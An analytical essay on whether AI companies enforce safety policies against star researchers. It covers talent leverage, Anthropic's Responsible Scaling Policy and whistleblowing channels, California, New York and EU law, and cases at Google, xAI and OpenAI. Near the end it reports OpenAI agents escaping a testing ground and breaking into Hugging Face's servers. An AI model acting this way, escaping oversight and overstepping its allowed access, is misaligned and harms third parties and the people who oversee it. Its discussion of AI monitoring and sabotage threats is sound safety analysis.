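The most famous figure is the signing bonus of up to $100m that Meta was reported to be offering top researchers in 2025, though it may never have been paid. According to 宁, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said publicly that Meta was making such offers, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed this, adding that the sum was cheap compared with the value these people create. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100m signing bonus and described the figure as a combination of different things. Altman and Mann had staff to keep, and Meta had other employees who might ask for the same, so all of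 them had an interest in how people understood the figure.

Records of people changing jobs are better evidence of outside options. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to a data firm cited by 宁. Leaving seems to be easy, but Meta also replaced almost everyone who left, though perhaps not with equally good researchers. Rapid hiring could explain why the same firm puts researchers' median tenure at Anthropic at only 0.8 years. Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150%, and when a group grows that much in a year, at least 60% of its members are new, so the median would be below a year even if nobody had left.

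钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, cites an estimate that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic's were to join OpenAI. If so, a threat to leave for the other company would be more credible from an OpenAI engineer than from an Anthropic one.

### Shares that tie people down

A large shareholding can weaken an employee's bargaining position as well as strengthen it. Of Anthropic's $98.2bn in options, $50.1bn had vested, meaning the holders had already earned them. The other $48.1bn still depended on conditions such as continued employment. Employees who resign lose their unvested stock, though a rival may compensate them for it. Hill's founder told CNN that few people had left Anthropic, because they knew what leaving would cost them.

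Once the shares vest, they have the opposite effect, because an employee with $40m of her own doesn't need the job or a rival's offer. Anthropic will spread the remaining accounting cost of another kind of stock award over about two years on average. If new awards don't replace the old ones, employees' leverage over the company may grow during that time without any change in their skills.

Anthropic is aware that it could lose important staff. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* relays a report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about keeping employees who are committed to its mission. Its interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Anthropic's prospectus describes competition for qualified employees as exceptionally intense, and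 Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* lists failure to retain key staff among the risks the company discloses. But companies list almost anything that might go wrong in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence of how much Anthropic depends on any one person.

### Threats to leave

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Within days more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* puts OpenAI's headcount that year at about 770. Altman was back in less than a week, and most of the board left.

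In Al-Najjar and Forman's model, nobody challenges the employer. OpenAI's employees did, and signing the letter that demanded Altman's return was much less risky because Microsoft had offered to hire everyone who left. They also had a financial reason to want him back, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. Even employees whom the company could easily have replaced individually became irreplaceable when they acted together.

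The staff were not defending anyone's right to break a safety policy, but the board supervised the chief executive and still couldn't enforce its decision. Moving enforcement to a board may therefore achieve little if most of the company would leave with the offender.

In summer 2025, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, left OpenAI for Meta. The Financial Times later reported, citing unnamed sources, that within days he had threatened to return and had signed OpenAI's employment papers. Meta then named him chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Zhao had been the laboratory's lead scientist from the start and that the title only made this formal. If the report is right, Meta responded as Emerson would have expected, by giving status to someone with a good alternative. Nobody has suggested that Zhao broke a rule.

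In January 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company much smaller than OpenAI, dismissed its co-founder and chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. OpenAI announced almost immediately that it was rehiring him and two colleagues. Press reports said that Thinking Machines had raised concerns about his conduct, while OpenAI told its staff that it didn't share them. What happened remains contested, and the dispute was not about a safety policy.

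Thinking Machines dismissed Zoph, its chief technology officer, although it could hardly do without him, so a company's dependence on someone doesn't always prevent a sanction. OpenAI also dismissed people in October 2026. But Zoph had a new job within hours, so dismissal seems to have done him little harm. By the summer Thinking Machines had lost four co-founders in a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). One of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly joined OpenAI two days after announcing that she was leaving for health reasons. Leaders elsewhere may have learned from this how quickly a rival can hire the people they lose.

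### What safety and security rules cost a researcher

Leverage only matters for enforcement if researchers have a reason to resist the rules. The most likely reason is inconvenience. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that security measures slow people down, and that employees get annoyed even when the company asks them to use a company phone or two-factor authentication. Leaving electronics outside the office would annoy them more.

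Some security measures also hinder research. A company can protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model, by letting fewer employees access them. Some of the employees who lose access then find it harder to contribute. If the company also keeps teams from seeing each other's methods, fewer people can spot mistakes.

Brundage argues that a security measure is untenable if it halves the speed of research or annoys researchers so much that they all leave for a competitor. Most measures have much smaller effects, but introducing them all at once would be disruptive, so companies tighten security gradually. He doesn't expect this gradual approach to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

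AI Lab Watch, a site that compares AI companies' safety practices, argues that strong security requires companies to act together. Reaching the strictest level on a commonly used security scale would probably take at least a couple of years, and a company that did it alone would slow its own development and become less competitive. Joint action would also prevent researchers who dislike the rules from escaping them by changing employers. But the site describes its claims about delay and lost competitiveness as impressions from conversations with security people, so they reflect insiders' beliefs more than measured effects.

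Estimates of the cost of safety testing are no more certain. In an exchange on the blog Strange Loop Canon, the writer Scott Alexander reported that people at AI companies had guessed it was about 1% of the cost of training a model, mostly from complexity, extra staff and delay. His critic objected that such a figure is only right if safety work can be kept separate from other work, and that in practice coordinating the two slows down the whole organisation.

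A safety policy that costs the company little can still be a large burden on the researchers who have to follow it. If access requests take up half an hour a day, a researcher loses about 6% of an eight-hour day, and the loss is greater if the delay comes the night before a deadline. She may care much more about that than about a 1% rise in the company's budget.

Some useful controls avoid this problem. Brundage points out that almost all work with AI models, including most research, doesn't require direct access to the weights. A company could therefore make the weights very hard to copy while still letting researchers use the models. As with the milder sanction in the earlier comparison, the best measure for a leader who depends on valued staff may be one that those staff barely notice.

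These arguments explain why a company might adopt weak rules for everyone, but not why it would enforce a rule against one employee and spare another. If Brundage is right, the fear of losing researchers has much of its effect when the company writes the policy. The company leaves out inconvenient rules, so researchers can't breach them.

### Safety staff with little political capital

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines a "rushed unreasonable developer", a company that is incompetent at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. Ten of its employees are seriously worried that its AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended. They have some freedom to build what they like, as people at start-ups often do, but they have to avoid causing trouble. Their best hope is to make it easier for the company to let them keep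 working than to fire them.

Where AI researchers have a lot of leverage over their employer, any measure that safety staff introduce must be cheap and demand little of their colleagues. Safety staff might be able to monitor the company's own AI systems, for instance, but they couldn't make every researcher wait for their approval. The company would probably drop a rule that seriously inconvenienced a star researcher before anyone broke it.

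Critics replied that even this is too hopeful, because almost anything useful affects someone's workflow. Changing a complicated system can break something, and asking a busy colleague for information takes up their time. One possible answer is to choose safety measures that also help the product, such as ones that catch its failures. The two sides disagree about how much ten people could achieve, but both assume that the ten couldn't impose a burden on their colleagues. The scenario is meant for planning research, and neither Shlegeris nor his critics present it as a description of a particular company.

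### Researchers who want stricter rules

Safety researchers can be hard to replace too, and some have used their position to ask for more oversight. The Brookings article describes AI staff who opposed military contracts, asked the US securities regulator to investigate their own company, and pressed executives to create new oversight bodies. Its author thinks technical staff may care more about the risks than their leaders do, but bases this view on personal experience and conversations, and doesn't count how many researchers hold it.

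Resigning is the most visible way for researchers to put pressure on their employer, but they lose their leverage as employees once they leave. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. This drew attention to the danger, but he could no longer refuse to work on a model or report a colleague's breach. Brookings notes that some researchers have resigned because they had too little influence over their company's direction, and that others take their place. A researcher who speaks out and stays may be harder to ignore. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has spoken publicly about extreme risks, and The State of AI suggested that his statements could embarrass the company if its prospectus played those risks down.

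Researchers have also acted together, as in the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", though its effect on their employers is hard to judge. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October filing as accepting outside evaluators inside the company but treating any slowdown in development as something the whole industry would have to do. The filing also gives employees some formal power through a special class of shares, which can vote only on certain limited matters.

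If many valued researchers want the rules enforced, their views can make punishing a star the better choice for the leader. In the earlier example, punishing the star had an expected cost of $10m and a gain of $1m. Suppose that three colleagues, each as valuable as she is, would each be 10 percentage points more likely to resign if she went unpunished. Each departure would cost the company $50m, so leniency now has an expected cost of $15m, and the company does better by punishing her. The colleagues' views have this effect only if they know about the breach.

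Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* reports that Amodei told investors Anthropic had been "very disciplined" about turning down technically talented people who didn't fit its culture. If that is accurate, the company does give up some talent for the sake of its values. But Amodei was trying to sell them shares, and rejecting an applicant harms a company much less than dismissing an employee who already knows its technical methods.

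### Whether automation will make researchers easier to replace

AI systems now do part of the research at these companies. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its workforce is small partly because of "how extensively our teams leverage Claude in their work". If a model can supply knowledge that only one engineer used to have, that engineer loses power, much as Crozier's maintenance workers would have if somebody had written a good repair manual.

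Automation could also make a company depend more on each remaining researcher. Suppose 100 researchers contribute equally to a project, and AI later allows ten to do the same work. Losing one of them would then remove a tenth of the project's capacity instead of a hundredth, at least until the company found a replacement. Those ten might also have access to more of the company's systems, so a breach by any of them could do more harm. OpenAI reportedly hired Weng to lead its research on AI that improves itself, which suggests that companies still compete for the people who direct the automation.

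The cases of Zhao and the staff who signed the 2023 letter show that AI companies can give way to people who threaten to leave. A leader might plausibly overlook a researcher's breach of a safety policy for the same reason, but neither case involved a known breach, so they don't show that this happens.

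## What AI companies' policies and the law say about staff who break the rules

Suppose a leading researcher at an AI company switches off logging on a new model because it slows her experiments, and a colleague notices. The company's written policies should settle who has to act, who decides and what can happen to her. The law may also give the company a reason not to ignore the breach.

### Anthropic's procedure, step by step

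Anthropic describes its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying it out. Staff can raise a suspected breach, anonymously or under their own names, with the officer or with at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the concern is about the officer, at least one possible recipient must be a board member.

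The rule about board members is an improvement. In December 2025, reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. The officer and the president were both co-founders, so staff had to report one co-founder to another. Anthropic revised its reporting policy in February 2026, adding more channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally is less risky for a witness than making an accusation, especially if the witness isn't sure what the rule covers.

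In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if a report proves correct, and to keep a record of the report and the findings. The RSP does not name an investigator or list any penalties. The Responsible Scaling Officer receives and deals with reports, but also interprets the policy and approves decisions to develop or release models.

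In December 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, who is also its chief science officer. His rank could make it easier to restrain a star researcher, but a chief science officer also needs the researchers he may have to discipline. And if he decides that the policy doesn't cover switching off the logs, there is no breach to punish.

Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on reports of possible breaches, whether or not the company has substantiated them. It hears promptly about a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk, and Anthropic may also tell the public about such a breach. The quarterly updates are a useful safeguard against the kind of collusion Tirole modelled, because a manager can't hide a report from the board by dismissing it. However, the RSP doesn't specify how much detail the updates must include, and directors would learn very little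 from an entry such as "one report, not substantiated". The updates also do little about the company's dependence on a researcher, since even a fully informed board might prefer to keep that person.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) calls for an "appropriate and proportional" response when staff break its rules, which could mean anything from a quiet talk to dismissal. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to treat two people alike for the same breach, and most employers keep similar discretion. Anthropic's records would let someone compare how it treated senior and junior staff, but the outside review it promises roughly once a year covers only whether it followed its main procedures. A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had investigated every report without checking whether it had treated valued researchers more leniently.

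### Which breaches the procedure covers

Most of the RSP consists of promises that only the company can break, such as publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic must describe its safeguards in these reports, then either keep its practices in line with the description or track and report noteworthy deviations. An individual's breach matters mainly because it may cause such a deviation. If a report described the logging, the researcher who switched it off might have caused one. Anthropic could apparently meet this commitment by disclosing the lapse, whether or not it disciplined her.

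AIWI notes that the reporting policy covers only breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published by December 2025. Those policies probably cover rules about company phones or laptops. So for many of the rules that researchers find most irritating, outsiders can't tell who decides what happens after a breach.

The RSP does mention powerful staff in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic thinks the company will probably need controls that stop employees, including the chief executive and the "most privileged technical employees", from getting around its usage rules. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi welcomed the recommendation about chief executives.

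Anthropic's plan for that stage is to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by both people and AI systems. This could detect a breach without relying on a colleague to report it, but someone would still have to act on any breach it found, as the hospitals learned with their hand-washing badges. The stage may already have arrived. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

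### Other companies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a series of scandals, and Anthropic published its own in December 2025. According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had by then published only fragments of their policies or nothing. This comparison covers only what companies have made public, and a company with an unpublished policy may still protect its staff well.

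Two figures from AIWI show why these policies matter. In 2021, 75% of the people behind successful cases at the US securities regulator had first reported the problem inside their company. People who first reported internally also made up 95% of the retaliation cases the regulator documented. These percentages describe different groups of people, so they don't show by themselves that internal reporting is much more dangerous than going straight to a regulator. An employer also can't easily retaliate against someone whose report it doesn't know about.

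OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, treats breaches similarly to Anthropic's. Under the April 2025 version, staff can raise concerns about violations, and OpenAI promises to investigate and take proportionate corrective action. A group of internal experts advises the company's leadership on whether safeguards are good enough. The leadership then decides, and the board can reverse its decision.

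The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI concentrate on models. Google DeepMind's internal councils review the company's response when a model reaches a warning level. Meta leaves decisions about risky models to senior leaders. xAI planned to make named employees responsible for particular risks, and recognised that staff can go to the government with concerns about imminent threats. These arrangements help a company decide whether to release a model, but offer little help to a manager who learns that a star researcher has switched off the logs.

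### What independent assessments found

In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

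The governance criteria include whether a company has a culture of speaking up, which is hard to judge from documents. A company could score badly because nobody wrote down that its junior staff readily challenge famous colleagues, or score well because of a paragraph its staff have never read. Speaking up is also only a small part of the total, so a low overall score isn't evidence that a company is lenient with its star employees.

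The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asks companies for a link to their public whistleblowing policy. Its survey form, in *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), defines such a policy partly by which concerns it covers and who can raise them. The answers can show whether a reporting channel exists, but not what happens when someone uses it to report a valued colleague.

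Sam Coggins and colleagues analysed OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework. They classified its provisions by how strongly each one encourages or discourages an action, from demanding it to allowing it or refusing it. They concluded that the framework does not guarantee any practice that reduces risk. It requests evaluation of only a small minority of the risks in a standard catalogue and allows the chief executive to release systems with very dangerous capabilities.

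"Guarantee" is a strict standard that almost any policy leaving room for judgement would fail, and the study doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any safeguards. But it identifies a problem for enforcement. If a framework lets the chief executive approve departures from the usual safeguards, any departure he approves in advance is an authorised exception, so an employee who thought it reckless could object but would have no breach to report.

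### Changing the rule

A company can also avoid enforcing a rule by narrowing it. In May 2025 Anthropic changed which of its own employees it had to guard against under its ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. At the time, Anthropic required it for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.

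Until 14 May, the only employees that Anthropic's security standard explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. From that date, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop theft by any employee with access to systems that process the weights. Many of its most valued researchers probably have such access.

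In the changelog, Anthropic gave these reasons:

- The weapons threat it was worried about involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a way to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards was more likely to cause that than theft.
- Relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they did not significantly affect the level of risk.
- For models that automate AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

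The first and third reasons are plausible. The second is weaker, because one thief could pass copies to any number of people. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely but doesn't limit the harm if it happens.

Greenblatt objected mainly to the timing. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that the ASL-3 protections were in place for it. He argued that companies aren't supposed to weaken a safety requirement just before they have to meet it. On its update page, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote.

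No employee is known to have broken the earlier rule, so the change isn't known to have spared anyone a punishment. It may have spared researchers tighter limits on access to the weights, and spared the company a delay, but this is inferred from the timing. Whether the change counts as dilution in Bozçağa and Holland's sense depends on whether the standard was originally meant to stop trusted employees. If Anthropic is right about the threats, the old wording required protection that the standard didn't need. Anthropic also published the change and its reasons, so Greenblatt could criticise it, which outsiders can't do when a manager quietly ignores a breach.

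The change affected only what the standard required. In October 2024 Anthropic had said it planned to give staff only temporary access to weights, with a colleague's approval each time, and to set up a programme against insider threats. It could still have done both after May 2025, but the standard no longer required it to stop these employees.

Anthropic had previously changed rules after failing to meet them. In 2024 it reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported several shortfalls. For example, it had completed one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and began tracking missing techniques systematically. Both responses seem reasonable for such small lapses, which Anthropic itself judged to pose minimal risk. But Anthropic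 was also judging its own compliance, and it concluded, among other things, that its policies needed more flexibility.

The change of February 2026 was much larger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first RSP had committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead, and that a board member contrasted the new approach with being tied to the mast. Being tied to the mast is a way to solve a commitment problem, like the leader's threat to punish a star. Anthropic concluded that its own threat to pause would be too damaging to carry out. It still promises to delay if it has a significant lead and can't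 make a strong case that the risk is contained.

Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect board members. The board can therefore stop a change that suits the company's leaders, but it can't easily judge whether they proposed it to avoid a conflict with researchers.

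### What the law adds

Companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. These laws mostly regulate companies.

| Measure | When it applies | What the company risks | Help for staff who report a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Up to $1m per violation | Anonymous internal channel, and protection from retaliation for certain staff |
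| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones | New York's general whistleblower law |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | EU whistleblower protection since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Since August 2025, for companies that sign | No separate fine, but signing helps a company show that it follows the Act | A promise not to retaliate, and yearly information about the company's whistleblower policy |
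| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing, because it is voluntary and unenforceable | No legal protection |

None of these fines the researcher who switched off the logs, and none requires her employer to discipline her.

SB 53 comes closest to addressing how companies treat individuals. Developers of the most capable models must publish a safety framework and comply with it if their annual revenue is above $500m. If a star employee's breach puts the company out of compliance, the company is liable. The company must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must not share it with that person.

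SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that logging has been switched off may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The employee's report must also concern a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage. Many individual breaches of a company's rules would fall far short of that level of danger.

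The company can also influence which rules become legally binding. In the RSP, Anthropic says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, criticised Anthropic for creating a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its RSP, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sets out this criticism and part of Amodei's reply, which listed steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including SB 53. If California enforces only the compliance framework, breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP would not by itself violate the duty to comply.

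Fines alone may be too small to change a company's decision about a star employee. In the earlier cost comparison, punishing her gained the company $1m at an expected cost of $10m. Even if sparing her were certain to bring California's maximum fine for one violation, the gain from punishing her would rise only to $2m. New York's $3m fine for a repeated violation would raise it to $4m. European fines could matter much more, because the maximum for a company with $50bn in annual turnover is $1.5bn. Even a 0.6% chance of paying that would close the $9m gap. In each case, a regulator would first have to find out about the breach.

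The EU code also asks signatories to set a security goal that covers insider threats. Anthropic signed the code two months after narrowing its own security standard, so it now has a reason outside its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to consider theft by employees. Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could discover favouritism by comparing how a company had dealt with similar breaches, but only if the company let the auditor see individual cases.

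Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that, according to Calvin, would override significant parts of state law. On 30 November Amodei proposed federal rules that would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let regulators block either step. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes these proposals. An evaluator who saw the researcher switch off the logs would not depend on her goodwill for a promotion. The wording of the law would determine whether evaluators could report a named employee's actions, and to whom.

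## Known breaches at AI companies and how leaders responded

An evaluator working inside an AI company might see a researcher switch off the logs and how the researcher's manager responded. Without such an evaluator, outsiders have to rely on journalists, lawsuits, former employees and the companies' own statements. No case reviewed here meets all four conditions for selective non-enforcement: the leader knew of the breach, could have acted, did not, and was or would have been harsher on someone less valued. The closest case happened in 2011, on a project to build self-driving cars.

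### Anthony Levandowski at Google

Anthony Levandowski ran the hardware side of Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. Charles Duhigg reported on Levandowski's years there in *The New Yorker* in 2018, relying partly on unnamed sources. Salon's *Google engineer triggered self-driving car accident that went unreported* (2018) quotes the main passages.

Google kept its test cars off certain routes that their software couldn't yet handle. While Isaac Taylor, an executive on the project, was on paternity leave, Levandowski changed the software so he could use those routes. Another executive recalled the two men shouting at each other when Taylor found out. Levandowski said the only way to show Taylor why his approach was necessary was to take him for a ride.

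Levandowski and Taylor were on the freeway in a self-driving Prius when it drove alongside a Camry near an on-ramp and left it no room to merge. A human driver could easily have slowed down, but the software couldn't handle the situation. The Camry's driver swerved onto the shoulder and then spun across the freeway into the median. Levandowski, the safety driver responsible for taking over when the software failed, swerved to avoid the Camry, and Taylor injured his spine so badly that he eventually needed several operations. They didn't go back to check on the other driver. Nobody told the police that a self-driving system had contributed to the crash, according to a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case*.

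Levandowski emailed colleagues a video of the incident, which he defended as a valuable source of data. Duhigg wrote that Levandowski kept his leadership role and went on taking cars on unofficial routes. Duhigg's account doesn't rule out a private reprimand, but Jalopnik says that Levandowski received no punishment of any kind.

Google told Duhigg that safety was its highest priority and called the crash "an unfortunate single-car accident in which another car failed to yield to traffic". In that statement, Google disputed who caused the crash, but not that Levandowski had altered the software or kept his role.

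Taylor clearly knew about the altered software, since he had argued about it before he got into the car. It is less certain that anyone above him knew. Colleagues received the video of the near-collision, but it wouldn't have shown why the car was on that road.

Google could presumably have disciplined Levandowski, but it is unclear whether anyone on the project could. Jalopnik's *'We Need To Fire Anthony'* describes later testimony by Chris Urmson, who came to run the project. When lawyers asked about Levandowski's poor performance reviews in 2013 and 2014, Urmson said they dated from a period when it was becoming evident that he, not Levandowski, was leading the project. In 2011 Levandowski may not have accepted anyone on the project as his boss.

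There is no evidence on the fourth condition, because Duhigg's account, as quoted, doesn't include a junior engineer who rewrote a test car's software and then injured an executive. Such an engineer would probably have lost his job.

Google may have been lenient because it depended on Levandowski. Uber bought his new company for a reported $680m in 2016, a few months after he left Google, so by then he had an excellent alternative to working there. But his superiors may also have liked the way he worked. According to KQED's *Anthony Levandowski*, Duhigg portrayed him as the kind of risk-taker that Google's leaders wanted for the project. Levandowski told Duhigg that "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern" if your job is to advance technology. If Google's leaders agreed, they may have seen his breach as a sign of commitment, much as the advisers in the dice game saw moderate cheating.

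The limit on routes was enforced partly by software, and it failed because the person it was supposed to stop could change that software. California did not require reports of collisions until 2014, so Google also had no duty to tell the state about the crash. Former executives told Duhigg that there had been more than a dozen accidents, at least three of them serious.

### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

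xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has twice blamed its own staff for changing the instructions of its chatbot Grok without permission. These standing instructions, called the system prompt, tell the model how to answer everybody.

In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" and that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. He said that Musk had not been involved at any point, and described the employee as a recruit from OpenAI who hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture".

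At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about baseball salaries. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said the change broke its internal policies and that whoever made it had circumvented the "existing code review process for prompt changes".

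A rule about who may edit a chatbot's instructions is a safety policy if it is meant to prevent harmful answers, though the two edits at xAI were closer to political bias than to physical danger. xAI admitted the breaches and, as the employer, could presumably have punished the people responsible.

xAI hasn't made public whether it did. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff behind the May change. It didn't identify the employee either, according to CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok’s unprompted ‘white genocide’ mentions*. A company might withhold a name to shield a star, but it might also do so to protect a junior engineer from a furious public. The employee in February sounds like a newcomer, which doesn't settle how valuable he or she was, since AI companies compete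 hard for one another's staff.

In May xAI promised further checks to stop employees changing the prompt without a review, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These process changes may do more good than a dismissal. But in February Babuschkin had said that the system was "working as it should", because outsiders could read the prompt and had found the problem. In May somebody got round the review. Either the review already existed in February and failed both times, or xAI introduced it after the February change and it failed within three months.

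### OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

The claims about OpenAI concern its chief executive and a partner company. OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board reviews its new models before release. A federal court in Oakland heard about the board in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission.

In recorded testimony, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said that Sam Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

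Murati testified under oath about a conversation she took part in, but she now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that she accused Altman more generally of telling one person one thing and another the opposite. Musk's lawyers used testimony from her and other former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its original structure, so the verdict is little evidence of whether Murati's account of the conversation was right.

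Her answer was also about what Altman said. It doesn't establish that the model went out without a review.

Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had released GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to a summary in NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* adds that this release was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

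Altman's dismissal may have been partly an attempt to enforce a safety process against the most powerful person in the company, though the directors' stated reason was that he had not been consistently candid with them. The attempt collapsed within a week, when the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft was also the company that released the model early, and a board can't discipline a partner's employees. It can only complain or risk an alliance that the company may badly need.

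A later investigation concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Altman was back in charge by then, so anyone with damaging evidence had a strong reason to keep quiet. That makes the investigation's conclusion less reassuring.

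### Lapses without an individual offender

Anthropic has reported its own failures to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, including a round of tests in its 2024 review that finished three days late. Its account describes these as failures by the company and names no individual responsible. Delays of this kind usually have several causes, and nothing in the account suggests that a valued researcher refused to do the tests on time. However, a report that describes only the company's failures would probably not reveal such a refusal.

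The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was much more serious. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Based on the dates in OpenAI's report, the company took about a week after the attack to discover that its agents were responsible. It later paused part of its training for two weeks.

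This was a failure of safeguards in a research setting, where staff run unreleased models and may treat the precautions as provisional. It doesn't show that OpenAI excused a researcher. The agents weren't employees, and the Associated Press doesn't identify anyone who broke a rule in how they set up the test. OpenAI's leaders also couldn't have knowingly overlooked the attack in the days before they learned that their own agents were behind it.

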